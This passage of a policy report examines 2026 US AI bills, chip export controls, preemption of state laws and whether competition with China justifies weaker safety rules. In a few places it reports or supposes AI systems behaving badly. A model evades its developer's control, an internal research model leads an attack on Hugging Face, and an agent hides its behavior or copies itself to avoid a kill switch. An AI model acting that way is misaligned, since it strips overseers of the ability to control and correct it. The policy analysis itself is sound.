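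Feith said the White House had recognized the problem in an April memo but not acted by June. He supported a bill to identify foreign companies that copy American models and to share warnings with the models' owners. Flynn also wanted Congress to consult the industry and then act against distillation. At another 2026 hearing, on Chinese copying of American models, a witness still told members to "hold the line on export controls and close the loopholes", according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America.

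### Three chip bills in the defense package

Three bipartisan bills would write tighter export controls into law. The table gives their main terms in early December 2026, as Eastland described them.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-level chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and limit Chinese AI companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad |
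| Chip Security Act | Have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Seek matching limits on chipmaking machines from allies, then impose American controls on foreign suppliers |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. That version would have given Congress 30 days' notice of certain licenses and let it block them by joint resolution, Kasanmascheff reported. In November lawmakers circulated a revised text that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips, according to Lau and colleagues, so the reported 18-month minimum may be a compromise.

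A ban at Blackwell level would not by itself have stopped the 879,000 H200 approvals in the November figures, because H200s are a generation older than Blackwell chips. It would write into law a limit that Trump already says he supports, making it harder for him or a later president to relax.

Flynn opposed the Chip Security Act because a government tracking requirement could make foreign customers fear that Washington controls American hardware. Europeans already worry about an American "kill switch" for cloud services. An industry group that includes Nvidia had also said that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. The group's objection became harder to defend on November 30, when Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud customers to use its own software, which can show where chips are. A determined smuggler might still defeat the software, and it does not resolve Flynn's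 concern about trust.

The MATCH Act goes furthest in limiting China's ability to make its own chips, but it depends most on other countries. Negotiators softened it so that companies such as the Dutch firm ASML could still service restricted machines in China with American permission. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China had denounced the plan to put all three measures in the defense bill.

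An earlier proposal by Banks would have let American customers buy AI chips before China could. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop it from that year's defense bill. At the December hearing Huang said that the best chips should go to American companies. Banks asked why, in that case, Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill, which Huang had called "detrimental". Huang said he did not recall the comment or know the details of the bill.

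On December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang, Scott approved including all three measures in the annual defense bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so his was the last approval needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law. As of December 4, the final text had not been published, neither chamber had voted, and the White House could still seek changes.

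## How the bills of 2026 settle safety against competition

The chip bills limit what China can buy, so members could support them without slowing American AI developers. Frontier safety bills regulate those developers. In September 2026, supporters of the safety bills faced a Speaker and a president who both said regulation could make America lose its lead.

### The September warnings and the White House accord

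On September 8, Jacob Coxon quit the AI industry after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build systems that improve themselves. Four days later, Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to make their models more capable at a slower pace. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours, The Straits Times reported. All three executives stood to profit from faster development, which makes their warnings harder to dismiss. However, a slowdown that applied to every company would also protect the ones already ahead.

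Mike Johnson warned on September 13 about losing the race to China as he argued against an emergency session that Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, had called for. He said lawmakers should not panic and should handle AI as they had handled earlier technologies. He wanted Congress to meet with the top executives, though three of them had just asked for slower progress. His argument is mainly against haste, so it has less force against a bill that members had been able to read since July.

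Trump rejected new rules more broadly, writing on September 14 that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Two days later, 107 House Democrats asked Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

At the end of the month, Trump signed the voluntary accord with company heads. *United States*, Tam's survey of frontier AI rules, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Besides Altman, Amodei and Musk, the signers included Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. AP reported that the accord left room for future regulation but dealt mostly with voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety.

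The accord makes it harder to argue that outside audits would give China the lead, because the companies have agreed to them in principle. But a law would stop companies from refusing an audit or setting all the terms.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill came from Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had defended the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On June 4 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It covered schools, workers, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier models. As a single bill it could have gone to eight committees, so the sponsors split it up. Eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

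The frontier safety rules became the FRONTIER Act. It was introduced on July 23 with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Several terms had changed since the June draft. The table draws on the two texts and on Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the draft with state laws.

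| Term | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Frontier developers with over $50 million in yearly revenue, with more duties above $500 million | Every frontier developer, with more duties at two higher tiers |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Outside checks | Licensed evaluator every six months | Yearly audit, plus a licensed evaluator for the largest companies |
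| Usual maximum fine | $1 million per violation per day | The same |
| Halting a model | No separate section | Emergency orders from the Commerce Secretary |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | No section in this bill |
| State laws | Override of laws on model development for three years | Narrower override with no end date |

Both versions define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the lowest tier includes any company that has trained such a model or started to. A "large" developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A "very large" one must pass the same tests at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A start-up that spent $200 million on a frontier model would have to publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents,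 but would not need an audit.

The tiers spare small competitors most of the cost. But a company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to reach a higher tier, so a laboratory with rich investors and little revenue would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent, even though it could still lose control of a model.

The computation threshold may also become outdated. Commerce officials could raise it but not lower it, even though better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that any such threshold would have to change for this reason. A developer that uses distillation might build a dangerous model without reaching the threshold.

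### How the bill defines a catastrophe

Both versions set the same scale for a catastrophe: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The July bill adds that the harm must come from a single incident. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must arise in one of three ways:

- The model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. The June draft did not list cyber weapons here.
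- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition covers misuse and loss of control, but not harms such as biased hiring software or a fall in share prices, however large.

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 did no reported damage on this scale. But the bill has a separate category, the critical safety incident, which includes loss of control even if nobody is seriously harmed. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the breach to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Large developers would also have to summarize the risks from models they use internally, usually every three months.

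### Safety plans, evaluators and emergency orders

A large developer would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The plan would cover how the company tests models, protects them from theft, and decides whether to release them or use them internally. An independent auditor would check each year whether the company had followed the plan.

A very large developer would also hire an evaluator licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The evaluator would judge whether the company's plan and safeguards were good enough and report at least every six months. Like the embedded evaluators Hobbhahn proposed, it could look at the company's unreleased models.

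The evaluator judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill does not list which benefits count, so a company could argue that keeping ahead of China is one of them. The competition argument might therefore come up again in each assessment.

The evaluator would recommend corrections but could not veto a release. The company would have two weeks to say what it planned to do, and the evaluator would then give an opinion on the reply. A company that failed to reply could be liable for up to $1 million a day, but the July bill sets no fine for rejecting the advice. A developer could also publish its report on a new model on the day of release. These duties would take staff time and money, but companies could carry out most of them during development without delaying it.

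The exception is emergency orders, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last 45 days. A final order would need written findings and could last 90 days, after which the Secretary could renew it on new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

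Forty-five days is a substantial part of the four to six months that Meserole said foreign developers needed to match American models. But an order would stop only one company's model, while other American companies carried on. The developer could also request a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. A court could not ordinarily review the order until it became final.

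The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That partly answers the five senators who complained in August, after the export restrictions on Anthropic, that government action was unpredictable. A company would at least know the standard, the deadlines and how to appeal. Officials could still restrict a model on other grounds, such as espionage.

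### The dispute over state laws

Trump has argued that letting states add their own rules is too risky in the race with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026). But six months after his December 2025 executive order, the administration had given no sign of suing a state over an AI law or withholding money. States had introduced more AI bills than the year before, some from Republicans. Companies that wanted a single national rule therefore needed Congress to pass it, which gave Democrats bargaining power.

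The June draft offered federal safety rules in exchange for a three-year halt to state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the override a "generational mistake" that would stop states from going beyond the federal minimum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft for addressing loss of control but thought it was too weak to justify overriding the states, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

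The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that many state laws do not separate building a model from using it, which makes the override hard to apply in practice. A state could still regulate how a company offers a chatbot to the public, but a law that required changes in the chatbot's training might fall under the override.

*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the AFL-CIO and Public Citizen also criticized the override, while two technology trade groups backed the draft. One of the two, the Information Technology Industry Council, later opposed location tracking for chips. But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* listed industry groups among the opponents. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

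Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia had already opposed similar attempts by the Federal Communications Commission to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

The sponsors narrowed the override of state laws in July. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose information about catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits, or report incidents. States could still protect children, enforce privacy and consumer law, and decide which AI systems their own agencies buy. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets.

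This change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But the July bill restricts the states for longer on frontier safety. The June draft's override would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it. The override is now permanent, so states could never require stricter audits than the federal ones.

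The override of state laws would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have at least a year before they had to publish a plan or hire an auditor. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, both states could lose their disclosure rules before the federal ones began. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, asked Congress to keep state laws in place until the replacements were ready.

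That request appears in *What They're Saying*, a collection of favorable reactions published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The source is biased toward the bill, but several of the groups it quotes also wanted changes. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", then said that passing it looked difficult.

In November Trahan was rewriting the bill and was prepared to go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, reported that the new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

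These changes would make the bill better for safety but harder to pass. An override that keeps stricter state laws in force would not give companies the single rulebook that Altman and Smith requested in 2025. For now the extra burden would be modest, since the three state laws largely overlap and apply mainly to a few large companies. Supporters of a ceiling worry more about what states might require later.

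### The Senate draft and the power to block a model

In September, Ted Cruz was negotiating a bill with John Thune, the majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar. The bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. The bill would also override state laws.

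In May 2025 Cruz had invited Altman to condemn "heavy handed prior approval", but now he was helping to write a bill that could stop a release. He described its subject narrowly, as catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. A senator can thus accept the competition argument in general and still make an exception for the worst dangers.

The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests, though Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. These two choices would largely determine how much the bill slowed developers, because a three-month test would delay them far more than a one-week test. Cruz had canceled a committee vote planned for the summer, saying he wanted to focus on child safety, and by mid-September the negotiators had published no text.

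### Kill switches, federal testing and a ban

Other proposals are narrower. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of powerful systems to keep the technical ability to shut them down. The Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown if a system caused certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, preferred a switch that only companies controlled. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that this was the only idea Congress could act on soon.

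A kill switch would barely slow development, which helps explain its appeal in both parties. It works only on systems that the company still runs, not on downloaded copies of open-weight models. A capable agent might also hide its behavior or copy itself before anyone used the switch.

The bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would apply earlier. Developers of advanced AI would have to join a Department of Energy testing program, and could not release a model if they refused. The tests would cover loss of control as well as misuse. The bill is closer to the licensing that the two senators proposed in 2023, although how much it slowed developers would depend on how long the tests took.

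The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, went furthest. It would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems, and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. If meeting any one of these were enough, the ban could cover models that companies already use, since AI now does a growing share of the leading developers' research.

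Their bill would slow American companies most, and an American law cannot pause work in China. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, planned to address that problem differently, with a bill that would let American laboratories and universities work with Chinese counterparts on shared safety measures, testing methods and ways to verify compliance. This work would not bind Beijing, but any agreement to slow down together would need such methods first.

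### Anthropic's own proposals

By early November, Anthropic had given members of Congress its own draft bill. It resembles the FRONTIER Act in its safety plans, outside evaluators and catastrophe thresholds, and it would override some state laws. The main difference is that, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that rule, because the government had forced it to withdraw two models in June without going to court.

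On November 30, Amodei outlined stronger measures, under which companies would assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and the government could block unsafe models. He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. He still opposed a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He therefore supported slowing down, but accepted the fear of China as a limit on how far to do so.

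Casar replied that Congress must ban AI that people cannot control. Safety experts said the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. The waiting period would also be as hard to police as Kokotajlo's limit on research computing.

The next table compares the main proposals. The last column is a judgment of how much each proposal would slow American developers if officials enforced it as written.

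| Proposal | Main duty | Who could stop a model | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Safety plans, audits, incident reports | Commerce Secretary, if catastrophe is imminent | Small without an emergency order |
| Senate draft | Design products to prevent catastrophes | The government, subject to challenge in court | Depends on the tests |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to shut systems down | Homeland Security Secretary, after certain incidents | Very small |
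| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Take part in federal testing | The law, if a developer refuses testing | Depends on the tests |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Testing, safety plans, outside evaluators | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Small without a court order |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Stop advanced development until an agency exists | The law itself | Large |

A few proposals would bring back licensing. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, wants AI companies to hold federal charters like those of national banks, and Congress would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that her framework does not define an "AI company". High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release, so the competition argument applies especially strongly to her plan.

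### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by December 4. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties.

On November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline for a SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Mark Warner had used the same name in July for a different plan, which would have NIST lead model testing and would ban software designed to get around models' safeguards. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework of 2023 also had bipartisan sponsors, but it never became a full bill.

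The proposals also differ on whether to give authority to Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security, NIST or a new agency. Each choice favors a different committee and would need different staff, so members who agree on testing may still disagree about who should do it.

AP reported on December 4 that the leading ideas were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules. Some members also wanted kill switches. Lawmakers had not agreed whether to override state laws. Beyer leads a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation with George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who in 2025 called AI systems that build their own successors a red line. The caucus has more than two dozen members, who plan to help write bills.

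A safety bill would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks that is achievable, but that the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto would be very hard to reach without badly weakening a bill. He thinks such majorities are more likely for incident reporting, whistleblower protection and perhaps kill switches, none of which would do much to slow a developer.

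Wiblin also cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, wanted to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development. That suggests members have more room to accept delay than Johnson's warning implies. But a general question about rules does not show how people would answer if they thought China would take the lead.

Bills that have not become law lapse when the new Congress convenes on January 3, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Cantwell, the likely chair of Senate Commerce, has her own framework, which would require developers to report loss of control over agents, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe self-improvement. In the House, a successor to the FRONTIER Act would probably go to the committee Pallone is in line to chair.

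## Does the argument from competition with China hold?

Members of Congress seldom set out the competition argument in full. Most said that China was close behind, or that rules slow companies down, and left listeners to fill in the rest. Five premises have to be true before it follows that Congress should reject a particular AI rule:

- The rule would slow American developers noticeably.
- The American lead is small enough for that delay to matter.
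- China would not restrain its own developers.
- Falling behind China would be worse than the harm the rule prevents.
- No other measure would protect the lead.

The answers vary from rule to rule, so the argument can succeed against one bill and fail against another.

### How much rules slow developers

Altman relied on the first premise in May 2025, when he told Cruz that a heavy system of prior approval would be disastrous. A month later Mahnken told the House China committee that too much emphasis on safety could reduce speed. Neither estimated the delay or expense a rule would cause.

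For the largest companies, the financial cost is probably small. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer needs a yearly audit only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, an average of about $333 million a year. If the audit and extra staff cost $5 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would add about 1.5 percent to that spending.

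When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the act's requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system priced at about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. The total is 5 to 9 percent of the system's price. But the commission was promoting the law and had no data on its actual costs. Its estimate also covered products such as hiring software, which are far cheaper to build than a frontier model, so the percentages do not apply to frontier models.

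Delay matters more than money to a company that expects a competitor's model within weeks. The best recent evidence on delay comes from the Commerce Department's export restrictions, which kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for most of June 2026. In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, its strongest model until then. *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (Chen, 2026) reported that the testing company Vals AI ranked Kimi K3 second overall, behind Fable 5. Anthropic had kept its technical lead despite the 18-day interruption.

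That was one short interruption, and it stopped sales rather than research. A rule that kept specialists busy with tests and paperwork all year could do more damage, because the people who understand a model well enough to test it could otherwise help build the next one. Nobody at the hearings measured this effect. The premise is therefore plausible for licensing and limits on research, but little evidence supports it for incident reports or published safety plans.

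### How far ahead American developers are

At a May 2025 hearing, Lummis put the American lead at about six months, and Su said China was catching up. After the release of Kimi K3, White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

Several groups measure the gap, but they measure different things. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days earlier a publicly available closed model had first reached the best open-weight model's score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

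The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's parameters on November 4, and it grew to 93 because no better open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days. The lag grows by a day each day until the next strong open-weight release, when it drops, so "three months" holds only for that date. Across the major releases that Raschka examined, the lag at launch was usually between two and six months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the United States trails China in models anyone can download.

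The gap looks wider in hacking. Barry compared models on an index of cyber abilities in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. It matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Government testers found gaps of similar size:

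- CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April on tasks from five fields and placed it about eight months behind the frontier.
- CAISI later judged GLM-5.2, which was out by June, similar overall to an American model of December 2025. In hacking it was similar to one of February 2026, so this model was closer to the frontier in cyber than in general ability.
- Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag in cyber at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

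A model four to seven months behind the best American models can be much less useful to an attacker. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in a simulated attack on a company network. It completed just over half of the steps on average, while the best American models, with their safeguards switched off, completed almost nine-tenths (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

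The most alarming figure comes from Stanford University's AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, even though private investors had put 23 times as much money into American AI, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). But a gap in test scores does not show how long China would need to catch up.

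The American lead has been steadier than reactions to individual models suggest. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a separate estimate, from May 2026, of a four-month gap between the best open and closed models. The two figures are not directly comparable because the open group includes American models.

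Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argued that Washington's alarm over the model's July release might be unwarranted. The blogger thezvi took a similar view in *On Kimi K3*, estimating that the model was at least four months behind the best closed models, and most likely six, partly because it seemed to do better on benchmarks than in practical work. An unofficial early calculation put its score exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. But thezvi also thought that AI now advances more in a month than it used to, so a lead of a given length is worth more.

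All these comparisons use released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The American lead could be longer than any of the published figures if American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do.

The second premise, that the lead is short, is correct: it is roughly three to eight months. Whether the lead matters depends on what the country expects to do with it. Those months can give hospitals and banks time to fix software before attackers have an equally good tool. They would matter far more if the first company to automate AI research then kept widening its lead over everyone else, as Kokotajlo fears. Customers using ordinary office software might never notice that a model arrived three months later.

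### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that American developers lead China by three months, that both countries would otherwise improve their models at the same pace, and that China's pace does not change.

If a law required a one-month test before each release and the developer kept working on its next model during the test, every model would come out a month late, but the delays would not add up. Customers would see an American lead of two months instead of three, but the lead in the laboratory would still be three months.

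Another law slows research itself by 5 percent, so American developers make 22.8 months' worth of progress in 24 months, a loss of 1.2 months. The loss grows over time, exceeding the one-month delay after 20 months and using up the three-month lead after five years.

The limit Kokotajlo suggested would at first cut companies' research computing to a fifth of what they have today. How strongly research depends on computing is uncertain, so the table uses two assumptions. In the first, research speed is proportional to computing, so it also falls to a fifth. In the second, research speed is proportional to the square root of computing, so it falls to about 45 percent of today's speed.

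| Rule | Loss after two years | Compared with a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| One-month test before each release | Releases one month late, no loss in research | One-third |
| Rules that slow research by 5 percent | 1.2 months | Two-fifths |
| A fifth of the research computing, square-root assumption | 13.3 months | More than four times |
| A fifth of the research computing, proportional assumption | 19.2 months | More than six times |

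With these numbers, neither of the milder rules would erase the lead within two years, while the cut in computing would cause a loss several times the size of the lead. Growth in total computing would reduce that loss, but the competition argument is still much stronger against Kokotajlo's proposal than against a month of testing.

The example also shows why the timing of a test matters. Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop its successor. This would interrupt research, and the delays could add up. A company that built four generations in two years would lose at most eight to twelve months, and probably less, since it could keep using the older model in the meantime.

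The assumption that China's pace does not change favors the competition argument. Chinese developers who copy American models would slow down too, so the lead would shrink by less than the table shows.

### Whether China would restrain itself

Ernst told the Senate in September 2026 that China would not pause if America did. Gallego doubted that the Chinese government would let rogue agents operate unchecked. In 2025, Mahnken had suspected that nobody in China was discussing such risks.

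China has binding AI rules, as Toner pointed out in 2024. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated content. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to ethical rules for AI and to monitoring its risks.

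The regulator enforces the rules for public services. In June 2025 it reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products in a campaign against misuse. The campaign also covered services whose operators had not registered them. American companies face no comparable federal check before they launch a chatbot.

These rules do little about loss of control. The assessments deal mostly with political content, discrimination and privacy. The 2023 measures exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so an internal research model like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face would be exempt. Toner and Gallego are right that Beijing regulates AI, but this does not show that Beijing limits how capable a Chinese model may become.

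Chinese companies have a mixed record on safety. Zhipu delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters while it finished safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. After the model's release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards in most of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but government testers reached similar conclusions about other Chinese models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the joint British and American tests, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did.

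So the third premise is largely correct about the most dangerous abilities, but it is wrong if it means that Chinese developers work without rules. That error matters for the claim that rules make a country fall behind in the race. Chinese companies narrowed the gap in hacking ability from between six and ten months to between four and seven, while their public chatbots had to pass a government assessment before release. Distillation and heavy investment may explain much of that progress. The assessments did not prevent it, though the companies might have moved faster without them.

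American policy also affects what China might agree to. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have called for a US-led global body to set AI safety standards, but the US government has dismissed calls for global governance, according to Dugan, in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. China might refuse to join such a body, or join and cheat, but it agreed in September to hold talks with the United States on superintelligence.

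### The race model

Peters's dilemma, in which one side's caution lets the other win the race, has a mathematical version that predates the hearings. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, works out how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first.

In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability between zero and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

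A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If enmity is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster.

The model then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve by changing only its own. Take the simplest case, in which *n* teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own. A team that gives up a little safety raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of letting another team succeed is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with a probability of 1/*n*, and in that case it has only made a disaster more likely. The gain and the cost balance when

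*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

Suppose, for example, that μ is 1, so that a team gains as much by dropping every precaution as by moving from the lowest ability to the highest. Two teams with an enmity of 1 each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams, it is 80 percent. If there are two teams and enmity falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety and the risk disappears.

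If the two hostile teams in the example know each other's ability, the chance of disaster rises from 50 percent to 67 percent, because the leading team can see how close the other is and keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. If that result holds outside the model, frequent public estimates of the gap between countries add to the pressure to reduce safety. But Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can damage the trust that teams need to reach an agreement.

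The same case supports part of the competition argument. A team with a large enough lead can be completely safe without losing the race, which is close to what Amodei told the Senate in 2023 about "breathing room". But the leader in the model is a single team. The United States has several leading developers, and a national lead over China does not give OpenAI a lead over Anthropic or Google. The American companies could keep cutting precautions to beat one another even if every Chinese developer stopped work. A rule that applied to every American developer would remove that part of the pressure, though it could not bind a Chinese competitor.

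The model is an aid to reasoning. It contains no data about AI, so its percentages depend on the numbers someone puts in. It assumes that only one team can win, that any added safety slows a team down, and that a disaster depends only on how careful the winner was. It leaves out governments that could impose rules and small accidents that teams could learn from. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, one reader suggested adding a regulator. Another comment raised the possibility that teams have to be safe in some respects for their AI to work in the real world at all. Clark later made much the same argument to the House.

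### Whether falling behind is worse than the harm

The model's enmity number corresponds closely to the fourth premise. A member who says losing to China is the worst possible outcome is choosing a value near 1, where the pressure to give up safety is greatest. The number does not go above 1, so the model excludes anyone who would prefer a disaster to a competitor's success.

Many members, including Cruz and Tim Scott, spoke as if the value were high. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. Brian Mast described America as the superhero and China as the supervillain, according to Senator Jim Banks's office (2026).

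A clear Chinese lead in AI could worsen both hacking like Volt Typhoon's and surveillance inside China, so there are good reasons for concern. But members rarely said what they meant by "falling behind", which can mean anything from having a model that scores slightly lower for a few months to permanent military inferiority. The estimates of the gap apply mainly to the milder case.

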